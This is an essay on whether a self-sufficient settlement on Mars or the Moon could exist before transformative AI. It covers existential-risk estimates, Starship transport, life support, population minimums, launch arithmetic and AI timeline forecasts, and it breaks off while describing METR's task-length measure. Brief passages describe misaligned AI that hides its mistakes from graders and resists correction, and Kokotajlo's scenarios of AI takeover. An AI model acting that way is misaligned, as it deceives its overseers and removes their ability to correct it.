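# Whether a self-sufficient space settlement could exist before transformative AI

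## What is being compared, and why would the order matter?

Advocates of space settlement often describe it as insurance for the human species. A disaster that ruined Earth could end humanity if everyone lived here, but a self-sufficient population on Mars or the Moon could survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued along these lines in the 1990s. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, now makes this argument to investors. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told them that moving beyond Earth would ensure "species-level redundancy", using the engineering term for having a spare that takes over when the main part fails.

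Many of the writers who worry most about human extinction consider artificial intelligence (AI) one of its most likely causes, and AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before any settlement can survive without Earth. A settlement meant as insurance against extinction would then come too late to protect against one of the largest dangers these writers identify.

### Insurance has to exist before the loss

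A settlement meant as a hedge, a precaution set up in advance to limit a later loss, has to be built before the catastrophe it guards against. The launch pads, factories and engineers that would build it are all on Earth, and a catastrophe large enough to make a second home necessary would probably also destroy the means of making one. Musk reasons the same way. In a 2020 conversation with Robert Zubrin, president of the Mars Society, he asked whether a self-sustaining city would come before or after a third world war, and he rated the chance of building one afterwards as low, according to Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city*.

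The urgency of the deadline depends on the danger. A large asteroid could strike in any century, so a settlement that became self-sufficient in 2300 would miss nearly three centuries of protection but still protect against every later impact. A ten-year delay would lose only ten years of that protection, which is very little. The arrival of very powerful AI happens only once, and if it goes badly, there may be no later period in which a settlement could help. The same delay could therefore remove all protection against AI, unless the danger persists long after AI arrives, in which case a late settlement would still have some value.

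It also matters whom a settlement would protect. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad on the value of preventing extinction, opens with Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. A settlement would save no one on Earth in either war, but it could leave people alive elsewhere after the second, so that later generations could still exist.

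Philosophers call a loss on that scale an existential catastrophe, and they call the chance of such a catastrophe existential risk. Nick Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad adopts, covers the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would qualify, as would a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild.

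Sagan called the period in which he thought humanity was living "the time of perils". He imagined intelligent species on many worlds discovering the laws of nature and, almost at once, building devices that could wreck their planets. Some set limits on what they may do and come through safely, while the rest perish. The time of perils hypothesis generalises this story into the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad calls the remaining risk post-peril risk, and he builds a formal model on the difference between the two levels. If the hypothesis is right, a hedge is worth most while the danger lasts, and a settlement that is ready only afterwards would have little risk left to protect against. Sagan also concluded that every surviving civilization has to become spacefaring to stay alive, which makes settlement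 part of the way out of the perilous period as well as a precaution during it.

### The test of self-sufficiency

A settlement counts as insurance only if it can outlive Earth. At the 2020 event, Musk said the "acid test" is whether Mars dies out if the ships from Earth stop coming, whether the reason is banal or nuclear war. In a later television interview, he said a Mars city that still needs resupply ships has created no life insurance at all, according to Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*.

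A self-sufficient settlement is a community beyond Earth that would survive and reproduce indefinitely if all shipments from Earth stopped. A dependent settlement would fail after months or years without them.

The International Space Station shows the difference. People have lived aboard it continuously since 2000, but it is a laboratory that depends on deliveries from Earth. SpaceX's Dragon capsule first brought cargo there in 2012, and Audacy's *What does the Trump-Musk feud mean* mentions the company's 32nd commercial resupply mission. If the deliveries ended, the crew would have to fly home. A research base on Mars would depend on Earth in the same way, but the trip home would take months, and after the kind of catastrophe that a self-sufficient settlement is meant to insure against, the crew might have no home to return to.

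The word "indefinitely" matters in the definition because a settlement that depends on Earth could still survive for years without it. A base with ten years of spare parts would get through a nine-year interruption, so it offers some protection if Earth recovers from a disaster in time to send ships again, but none if Earth never recovers. Dependence can also be hard to see. A town that grew all its food and made nearly all its machines, but imported its computer chips, might look independent for years until the last chips wore out.

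Population is a poor test of self-sufficiency. Musk's pay package at SpaceX grants him a billion restricted shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least one million people exists on Mars, according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Neither condition, as she reports them, requires the colony to survive without Earth. A million people could live on Mars and still depend on shipments from Earth for food, air and spare parts. A first landing, base and even city could therefore come well before self-sufficiency, which is what matters for insurance. The same caution applies to the Moon, where SpaceX now wants to build a "self-growing city" before building one on Mars, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*.

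### What the AI side of the comparison means

Writers on AI use several terms for the systems they expect, and they often blur them.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that took over most of the world's scientific research would probably qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so one system could both draft contracts and design bridges. Forecasters give different dates for AGI partly because they define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, as chess programs already do at chess.

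None of these terms implies that the system is dangerous. Most of the writers here are concerned about misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. For example, a system trained to earn good marks from human graders might learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence with the same habit might hide much more, and its makers might be unable to correct it.

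Transformative AI and AGI can be different things, though the press tends to treat them as one. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, uses both names for AI that can replace humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes how AGI could exist while the economy hardly changed. A government requisitions the country's big computing centres and trains a system with human-level abilities, but each hour of the system's thinking costs $10,000. The AI transition is the whole period in which AI goes from a tool under human direction to the main driver of science, industry and power. AGI could appear early or late in that period.

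### How much of the risk comes from AI?

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives widely cited estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. The figures in the right-hand column below come from simple division and ignore the small overlap between risks.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Share of his total |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006% |
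| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 100% |

SpaceX told its investors that it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. Ord ranks that fate among the least likely of the existential risks he estimates. A settlement that protected perfectly against every natural disaster, but nothing else, would lower his estimate of the total risk from about 16.67% to about 16.66%. A settlement that protected against everything except AI would still leave a risk of about 1 in 10, which is more than half of Ord's total.

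These figures are Ord's own judgements, and he warns readers against treating them as objective or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude. He also wrote before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so the figures don't reflect the AI systems that have appeared since. Other high estimates measure different things. Thorstad cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave a 50% chance of the collapse of civilization by 2100, and a 2008 conference in Oxford whose participants gave a median chance of 19% for human extinction by the same year. These two estimates don't really conflict, because an event could be far less severe than extinction and still count as collapse.

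AI's share of the total risk is sensitive to the probability assigned to misaligned AI, which is the number people disagree about most. Someone who accepted the rest of Ord's table but put that probability at 1 in 100 would attribute only about 13% of the total to AI. For that person, a settlement could be useful insurance even if it gave no protection against AI. It would still have to protect against engineered pandemics, which Ord also ranks among the largest risks and which a single infected ship might carry to the settlement.

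### Which date counts

A hedge against AI has to be ready by the time AI *could* first cause a catastrophe, not by the date one actually happens, just as a homeowner prepares for a fire without knowing when it will come. Forecasts mostly give dates for other events, because forecasters prefer events they can define and check. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Kokotajlo quotes, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. That would raise growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, enough to double the economy in under three years.

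Kokotajlo doubts that such a milestone is a good indicator of danger. He points out that growth and catastrophe may require different abilities, and that each follows the relevant ability after its own delay. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and displace established rivals, and the AI has to be cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers. Taking over a government might need only one very capable system, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This overstates European control, since Europeans had barely entered much of the American interior by then, and Kokotajlo himself advises against relying heavily on the analogy.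 He also accepts that growth could speed up years before AI becomes a serious threat.

AGI is an uncertain marker too. A forecast of AGI is about what a system can do, but a catastrophe also depends on who controls the system, what it can reach and whether its safeguards hold. AGI could exist for years without disaster, or weaker systems could do decisive damage before it arrives. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines modest AI programs spreading through the economy and earning so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing them down, even though research on making their successors safe has fallen behind. He uses "the point of no return" for the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and he thinks it might come years before any AI takes over.

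For a settlement, the deadline probably lies somewhere between the point when humanity loses its chance to steer AI and the catastrophe itself. Supply ships might keep flying for some years after that point, and settlers could use those years to finish becoming independent. But people who are losing control of the future are presumably also losing control of their rockets and factories. Published forecasts of AGI or economic growth can therefore only approximate the real deadline, with an error of perhaps several years in either direction. An error of that size would determine which came first, the settlement or the deadline, if the two dates were close, but it would hardly matter if they were many decades apart.

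### Three separate questions

Judging which would come first requires estimated dates for a self-sufficient settlement and for dangerous AI, each with its uncertainty. Whether coming first would help is a separate question. An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth might follow the settlers, in which case even a settlement established first would still protect humanity against asteroids but not against AI.

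AI could also change the settlement schedule, so the two timelines are not independent. SpaceX writes in its prospectus that AI could accelerate space exploration. In the plan Roytburg describes, robots would build the habitats, grow the food and make the fuel, controlled by AI running on Mars because signals from Earth take too long. If AI of that kind is necessary, settlement could come much sooner than human engineers alone would manage, but only after AI had grown powerful enough to run an industry on another planet. By then, the danger that the settlement was supposed to insure against might already have arrived.

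## How soon could a settlement survive without Earth, if AI does not speed up the work?

Suppose people build the settlement with roughly the tools of late 2026, and AI and robots help them no more than they help engineers on Earth now. Before the ships from Earth could safely stop, the settlement would need heavy transport with refuelling in orbit, a large supply of power, systems that renew air, water and food, healthy pregnancy and childhood in low gravity, and local manufacture of everything that wears out. Transport has to come first because everything else arrives by ship, and engineers have made most of the recent progress there.

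### Heavy transport

Plans for a large settlement mostly rely on Starship, SpaceX's two-stage rocket. A booster called Super Heavy lifts the upper stage, also called Starship, which carries the cargo. SpaceX intends to land and reuse both stages. It designed the current version, V3, to carry 100 tonnes to Earth orbit while remaining fully reusable, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing defines such payload figures as theoretical values from computer simulations, so real loads may be smaller.

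Starship V3 first flew in May 2026. One engine on each stage shut down early and the booster missed its planned splashdown point, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). The upper stage first reached a stable orbit on 28 September, according to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026). On 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage after 22 hours in orbit, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster on that flight and has still never recovered both stages from one mission. The heat shield is not yet fully reusable.

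Refuelling in orbit is the larger gap. A Starship that reaches orbit with a full load has burned most of its propellant, so tankers must refill it before it can leave for the Moon or Mars. The liquid methane and oxygen are so cold that they can boil away in storage, and in weightlessness they don't settle at the bottom of a tank where a pump could reach them. SpaceX had not yet shown that it could transfer them between ships in orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Until it does, Starship can carry heavy cargo only as far as Earth orbit.

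The same gap is delaying the American return to the Moon. NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to build a lunar version of Starship for a launch in 2024, a date many people already thought unrealistic, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). Four astronauts did fly around the Moon in April 2026. In October NASA (2026) confirmed that the next mission, Artemis III, will only practise docking with test landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and that Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028 with a lander from either SpaceX or Blue Origin. Outside experts doubt even the 2028 date, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026).

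China has a slower and more cautious plan, which the programme's deputy chief designer presented on 3 November (Williams, 2026, *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing*). A Russian summary, *Китай расписал три беспилотных испытания перед первой высадкой тайконавтов на Луну* (2026), lists three uncrewed rehearsals: a docking flight to China's space station in early 2027, a lunar landing and take-off in 2028, and a run-through of the whole mission in 2029. The first has already slipped from 2026. Two astronauts would then land before 2030 and stay for about three days. A spokesperson told a press conference on 24 November that preparations for the lander's first flight were going to plan (Global Times, 2026, *China to conduct key tests for crewed moon landing*).

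These plans are for visits, and plans for what comes afterwards are vaguer. NASA hopes for a long-term human presence on the Moon by the mid-2030s, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026). It has also dropped a planned station in lunar orbit in favour of a surface base costing roughly $20 billion, according to Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026), which cites Reuters. Such a base would be a dependent settlement at best.

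Mars is harder to land on than the Moon because its air is thick enough to burn a ship but too thin to slow a heavy one. The heaviest payload anyone has landed there, NASA's Perseverance rover, weighs about a tonne. Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer at the University of Bordeaux who belongs to a French society that promotes Mars exploration, warned in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) that qualifying SpaceX's vehicle to land on Mars and take off again could take several decades.

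### Power, air, water and food

Spacecraft have run on solar panels for decades, but a settlement needs much more power than any spacecraft has used, and needs it even at night and during dust storms. The usual proposal is a nuclear reactor, but no one has yet run one on the surface of another world. NASA plans to launch a reactor-powered spacecraft, Space Reactor One Freedom, in 2028, according to MeriTalk.

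Refuelling the ships might be the settlement's largest use of power. If the ships are to fly home and be used again, the settlers have to make the propellant on Mars from ice and the carbon dioxide in the air. The chemical reactions require a minimum of about 4 megawatt-hours per tonne. If one return flight takes 1,000 tonnes of propellant (a round number for illustration) and the settlers have 26 months to make it, they need about 200 kilowatts of continuous power per ship before any losses, roughly twice what the International Space Station's solar panels supply.

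Recycling is further along. NASA reported in 2023 that the station's equipment recovers 98% of the crew's water, although the crew still eats food from Earth. An instrument on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023, which would last one person a few hours. Food is harder, because crops, microbes and people have to stay in balance inside a sealed space. Eight volunteers sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glasshouse complex in Arizona, for two years from 1991, and the oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. In a later Chinese experiment, Lunar Palace 1, crews took turns living in a sealed habitat for a total of 370 days, with better results.

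A Mars settlement could use local ice and carbon dioxide to make up for recycling losses, so its recycling doesn't have to be perfect, but its equipment can never stop for long. The closed-habitat experiments in Arizona and Beijing tested biology much more than repairs, because hardware was available a short drive away.

### Children

However well its machines work, a settlement can't last without Earth unless it can raise healthy children. The evidence is thinnest on whether this is possible. No woman has carried a pregnancy in space, and no one has reported a mammal being conceived, carried and born there. Astronauts have spent months in weightlessness, which weakens muscle and bone, but the only people who have lived in low gravity are the Apollo crews, who spent at most about three days on the Moon. Martian gravity is 38% of Earth's and the Moon's is about 17%. No one knows whether either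 is enough for a skeleton to form normally.

Before any settlers left, researchers could use mice to test whether several generations stay healthy in Martian gravity, which a centrifuge in orbit can imitate. Mice breed within a few months, so this could take a few years, but it would not show whether people would stay healthy too. The first children born on Mars would take about 20 years to grow up, and it would take a few more years to learn whether they could have healthy children themselves.

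Radiation adds to the uncertainty. Salotti suggests that settlers might prefer sunlit rooms to full shielding, even if this shortened their life expectancy by perhaps three to five years. Adults can accept that risk for themselves, but a fetus would be exposed without a choice and is probably more sensitive to radiation.

A settlement might become self-sufficient in 2060, but nobody could be sure until the first generation born there had raised children of its own. In the meantime it would already work as insurance, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it or spend money on something else would have to guess.

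### Everything that wears out

Salotti estimates that vehicles, computers and robots last about ten years, so a settlement that imports them would have about that long after the last ship lands to start making replacements. That would mean mining and refining ore and making metal parts, glass, plastics, wire, seals, bearings and motors, along with the machines that make all of these. Astronauts have printed plastic and metal parts aboard the International Space Station using material from Earth, but nobody has smelted metal from rock on the Moon or Mars.

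Computer chips are the standard example of the difficulty, because a modern chip factory depends on extremely pure chemicals and on machines that only a few companies can build. Chip production is hard to arrange even with Earth's suppliers at hand. SpaceX wants to make chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, but in June 2026 it told investors that it had agreed on only a general framework with Tesla, and that specific projects, timelines and budgets were still undecided.

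Chips are light enough that a few tonnes of spares might keep a small town's equipment running for decades, and older, cruder chips are much easier to make than the newest ones. Medicines are harder to stockpile because they degrade within years. A settlement could use microbes to produce some of them, including insulin and many antibiotics. Others require long chains of chemical steps, each with its own ingredients, and stockpiling them would only postpone a shortage.

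### Why population estimates run from about a hundred to a million

One estimate near the bottom of this range comes from Salotti, who asks how many people it takes to do all the work of staying alive. Each person has a limited number of working hours in a Martian year, and each activity needs a certain number. A group survives if

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{n^{\alpha_i}} < 0.3125\,T$$

Here $n$ is the number of settlers, $T$ is the Martian year of 16,487 hours, and $r_i$ is the time that a person living alone would need for activity $i$. The exponent $\alpha_i$ measures how well people can share the work. One air system can serve everybody, so air management has an exponent of 0.7. A lone settler would spend 380 hours a year on it, while each of 110 settlers would spend only about 14. Health care is harder to share, so its exponent is 0.1. The work per person falls as the group grows, and Salotti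 finds that it first fits into the time available at 110 people.

Salotti's published numbers don't quite give a minimum of 110 people. With 110 people, his tables require about 6,800 hours of work per person, but 31.25% of a Martian year is only about 5,150 hours. The required and available hours match at roughly 250 people. The 31.25% also looks like a mistake. Salotti gets it by taking three quarters of 41.7%, to allow for children and the elderly, but 41.7% is the share of time he assigns to sleeping, eating and washing. Three quarters of the remaining 58.3% is nearly 44%, which would lower the minimum to about 93. The result is also sensitive to guesses about industry. Moving only the industrial exponents to the bottom of the ranges he gives raises 93 to about 220. The order of magnitude therefore holds, but the exact figure of 110 deserves little weight.

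Salotti's number is for settlers who arrive at a base someone has already built and get by without computers or robots. They live under one dome, grow food in glasshouses and make iron, glass, simple vehicles, solar cells and spacesuits, which he admits would be difficult without modern tools. They would gradually rebuild a modern society over centuries. He calls the estimate rough and says that a small group should start with large reserves, because one accident could destroy much of its ability to produce anything.

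Other methods give different minimum populations. In simulations that Salotti cites, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi modelled inbreeding and random deaths over many generations and found that a crew of 98 could reasonably survive. *Mars Colonization*, a 2018 paper, cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that long-term survival takes at least 5,000 people, and predicts that reaching that size would take several decades after the first successful mission.

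SpaceX's figure of a million people is for a city with an industrial economy. Such a city has to be large partly because modern industry needs many kinds of specialist, which a count of working hours does not capture. The US government's classification lists more than 800 occupations. Salotti's 110 settlers would include about 80 full-time workers, so each would have to master ten occupations, whereas a million people could supply hundreds of workers for each occupation. Even a million may be too few. Estonia has more people than that and still imports most of its medicines and machines, and it does not have to maintain equipment to keep its air breathable, as a space settlement would.

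The estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. About a hundred people might supply the labour for bare survival, if nothing went badly wrong. A million might sustain something like present technology, though that round number does not come from a published calculation. To serve as insurance, a settlement needs enough people to replace its own life support and recover from bad luck. That number is probably well above Salotti's figure, but it may be well below a million if the settlers accept simpler machines.

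### The landing arithmetic

Musk has often said that a self-sustaining Mars city would need about a million tonnes of cargo. At 100 tonnes per landing, that is 10,000 landings. Ships have to leave when Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip, which happens about every 26 months. Suppose five ships land in the first window and the number doubles in each later one. After $k$ windows the total is $5(2^k-1)$, which is 5,115 after ten windows and 10,235 after eleven. There are ten gaps between eleven windows, so the landings take about 22 years, with half the cargo arriving in the last window.

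Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Landings needed | Windows | Years from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 100 tonnes each, doubling every window | 10,000 | 11 | 22 |
| One landing in five fails | 12,500 | 12 | 24 |
| Each ship lands only 50 tonnes | 20,000 | 12 | 24 |
| Landings grow by half each window instead of doubling | 10,000 | 18 | 37 |
| Doubling stops at 500 landings a window | 10,000 | 26 | 54 |
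| A small outpost needing 10,000 tonnes | 100 | 5 | 9 |

Halving the payload delays self-sufficiency by one launch window, because a fleet that keeps doubling soon makes up the difference. Slower fleet growth delays it by decades. Whether Starship will carry 100 tonnes or 70 therefore hardly affects the date, which depends largely on who will pay for thousands of flights.

Doubling every 26 months is fast, but SpaceX has done something similar. Its Falcon 9 rocket flew twice in 2010 and about 165 times in 2025, doubling about every 28 months. That is the best evidence for the optimistic schedule. However, Falcon 9 had paying work, much of it launching SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites, and its flight rate doubled between six and seven times. The Mars plan needs ten consecutive doublings and has no obvious customer.

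The base case also leaves out passengers and tankers. Carrying a million passengers at 100 a ship, the number SpaceX has aimed for, would take another 10,000 landings, although births on Mars could replace some of them. Tankers would add even more launches. If each departing ship needs ten tanker loads, again a round number, 10,000 landings would require 110,000 launches and put 11 million tonnes into orbit. SpaceX says its rockets had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by March 2026. In the last window, it would have to launch about 70 times a day for 26 months, compared with four Starship flights between late May and mid-November 2026.

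The launch cost is large but not absurd if SpaceX meets its price target. The company wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. At $185, launching eleven million tonnes would cost about $2 trillion, or about $90 billion a year over 22 years, which is about five times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. At the $2,700 per kilogram that the filing gives for the first Falcon 9, it would cost about $30 trillion. Neither figure includes the cost of the cargo, ships lost on the way or wages on Mars.

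A doubling schedule also leaves little time to learn from problems. If the settlers find in the eighth launch window that their children's bones aren't growing properly, or that a seal fails after six years, thousands of ships will already be on order. A careful programme would pause to check for such problems, but waiting for one generation to grow up would add about 20 years, nearly as long as the whole transport schedule.

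### Musk's dates and their record

Musk has given dates for Mars in public for at least a decade, so there is a record to check.

| When | What he forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The first crew leaves for Mars in 2024 | No Starship had left Earth orbit |
| 2020 | People on Mars by 2026 | Nobody had travelled beyond the Moon |
| February 2026 | A Moon city in under 10 years, a Mars city in 20 or more | Too early to judge |
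| July 2026, as reported in the press | Self-sustaining Mars cities between 2045 and 2055 | Too early to judge |

Both forecasts that have come due missed by a wide margin. In 2016 the first crewed departure was expected to be eight years away. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2026 SpaceX was aiming to send cargo without a crew as early as 2028. If a crew waits for one successful cargo landing, it can't leave before the next window, in early 2031, more than four years away. The expected wait has therefore shortened by about four years in ten years of work. At that rate, the first crew would leave in the late 2030s. So few data points prove very little, and 2026 was a better year for Starship than most, but it would be a mistake to ignore the record altogether.

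SpaceX sometimes keeps its dates. It told investors that Starship would begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and Starship did so on 28 September. Like most engineering organisations, the company seems to forecast well when a milestone is months away and badly when it is many years away, and all the milestones that matter for self-sufficiency are many years away.

SpaceX is more careful where its forecasts have legal weight. Its prospectus gives no timeline for Mars because the technology is new and unproven, as Gioino notes. In an earlier filing, SpaceX warned that settlements on the Moon and Mars might never be commercially viable (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). Musk's pay award for a colony of a million people has no deadline either, but according to SpaceX, he has to be working at the company when the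 colony reaches that size. He was born in 1971, so he would be about 74 in 2045 and 84 in 2055. The award gives him a reason to hurry, but it is weak evidence that the board expects him to succeed.

Musk's older estimates of self-sufficiency were more cautious than his recent ones. In his 2016 talk *Making Humans a Multiplanetary Species*, he said that a fully self-sustaining civilization on Mars would probably take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. If that ship leaves in late 2028, that means about 2068 to 2128. The dates reported in July 2026 are close to what the landing arithmetic gives if nothing is delayed, which is about 2051, or 22 years after a first landing in 2029.

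*A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, makes the fullest case against settling space quickly. The Weinersmiths began as enthusiasts but concluded that nobody knows enough about reproduction in space, closed ecosystems or space law to settle soon. They recommend decades of research followed by a large, well-prepared move, which they call "wait-and-go-big". They disagree with Musk partly about how people should learn. SpaceX improves rockets by flying them, watching them fail and building better ones. This has worked very well, but it would be cruel to study childhood in space the same way. For the engineering, though, Musk's approach is better, because no amount of research on Earth will show which pump seals survive ten years of Martian dust.

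Prediction markets have mostly covered nearer events. In June 2026, traders on Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending humans to Mars by 2030, according to Gioino. The only launch window left before then opens in late 2028, so a crew would have to fly alongside the first cargo ships, and a probability near 20% looks too high. A market on the first crew also gives little information about self-sufficiency. A bet that pays out in 2080 attracts few traders, and even then it would be hard to judge whether a settlement needed nothing from Earth.

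### Would a city on the Moon pass the test?

Building would be faster on the Moon than on Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon in any month and arrive within days, so engineers could test a machine, fix it and send the next version many times in the 26 months between launch windows to Mars. If a Moon city could survive without Earth, the range of dates might be decades earlier.

Musk's term for a Moon city, "self-growing", describes something weaker than self-sufficiency. A city could expand using local metal, glass and solar cells while still importing everything the Moon lacks. Apollo samples contain only traces of carbon and nitrogen, which food, plastics and people require. Permanently shadowed craters near the poles hold some of both, along with ice, but nobody has mined them or knows how much is there. A city that recycled well could live for a long time on a stock from Earth, since nitrogen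 can be reused. The shortage would limit how far the city could grow and how many leaks it could survive.

Power is another problem on the Moon, because nights in most places last about two weeks and crops would need artificial light throughout. Salotti suggests that 110 people might be too few there for this reason, though he hasn't done the full calculation. A few ridges near the poles get almost continuous sunlight, which would help the first groups to settle them. The Moon's gravity is less than half that of Mars, so evidence that children can thrive on Mars would not show that they can thrive on the Moon.

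SpaceX's business plans also favor trade with Earth over self-sufficiency. SpaceX wants a lunar presence chiefly to expand AI computing in space, and it intends to build a launcher on the surface that throws payloads off the Moon without rockets. A city with this purpose would sell to customers on Earth and buy what it couldn't make. Quick, cheap deliveries would also weaken the reason to make difficult products, such as medicines, locally. A Moon city could pass the test in principle, but someone would have to choose to pay for independence, and the existence of a large lunar city by 2036 would be little evidence that anyone had. NASA hopes to have a long-term presence at a base by about the same date.

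### A range of dates

The earliest defensible date for a settlement on Mars that could survive without Earth seems to be around 2060. This requires cargo landings from the 2028 launch window, a crew in the early 2030s, births within a few years, and a fleet that doubles in every window. The million tonnes would be in place by about 2051, and the first children born on Mars would reach adulthood at the end of the 2050s. A date in the 2040s would need either a much smaller settlement, close in size to Salotti's, or a pace that no comparable project has achieved.

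Slower progress seems more likely. If the first crew leaves around 2040 and landings level off at a few hundred per window, delivering the cargo alone would take until the 2090s. Closing the last gaps in manufacturing could take several more decades. Without extra help from AI, a reasonable range for self-sufficiency is therefore about 2060 to 2150, with the middle near 2100. There is also a substantial chance that it never happens, because the money runs out or people can't raise healthy children in Martian gravity. These dates are judgements based on the arithmetic above, and someone who trusted Falcon's growth rate more, or Musk's record less, could reasonably move the middle by 30 years.

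Early dates deserve some weight because a small outpost might be able to survive without Earth. If a few hundred people could keep themselves alive with 10,000 tonnes of well-chosen equipment, five launch windows would be enough to deliver it, and the transport could be finished around 2040 on SpaceX's present schedule. The tonnage doesn't rule out such a community, but it would be poor and fragile, and it would have no time to learn whether its children were healthy before it depended on them.

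Of the assumptions behind the range, steady growth in flights affects the estimated dates most, and it requires someone to keep paying for a city that earns little. Whether children can grow up healthy in a settlement is closer to a yes-or-no question, and researchers could begin to answer it with mice within a few years. The assumption about manufacturing is the weakest because progress is so hard to measure. A settlement that makes 99% of its goods by weight could still depend on Earth for an essential catalyst, vaccine or bearing.

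## When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach milestones other than transformative AI, from software that replaces programmers to machines that can do every human job. Their dates range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond, partly because they define these milestones differently.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave separate forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland of when an automated coder will arrive. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave even earlier dates for two harder milestones. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has two questions about general AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research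 Institute questions a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | AI Futures Project, April 2026 |
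| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
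| "Weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| "First general AI system" | One system passes a long conversation test, a broad knowledge exam and a programming test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 |
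| AGI | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100 and, if so, a median of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 |

Single dates in the table are medians, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century, which its panel considers 80% likely. The panel therefore gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and its overall median is later.

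The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some questions about tasks and others about occupations. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so these dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the time that economic deployment takes, but in both cases AI Impacts asked about feasibility. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Neither the 2047 median nor the 2116 median is the settled view of the field.

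### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Many of the short forecasts start from a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

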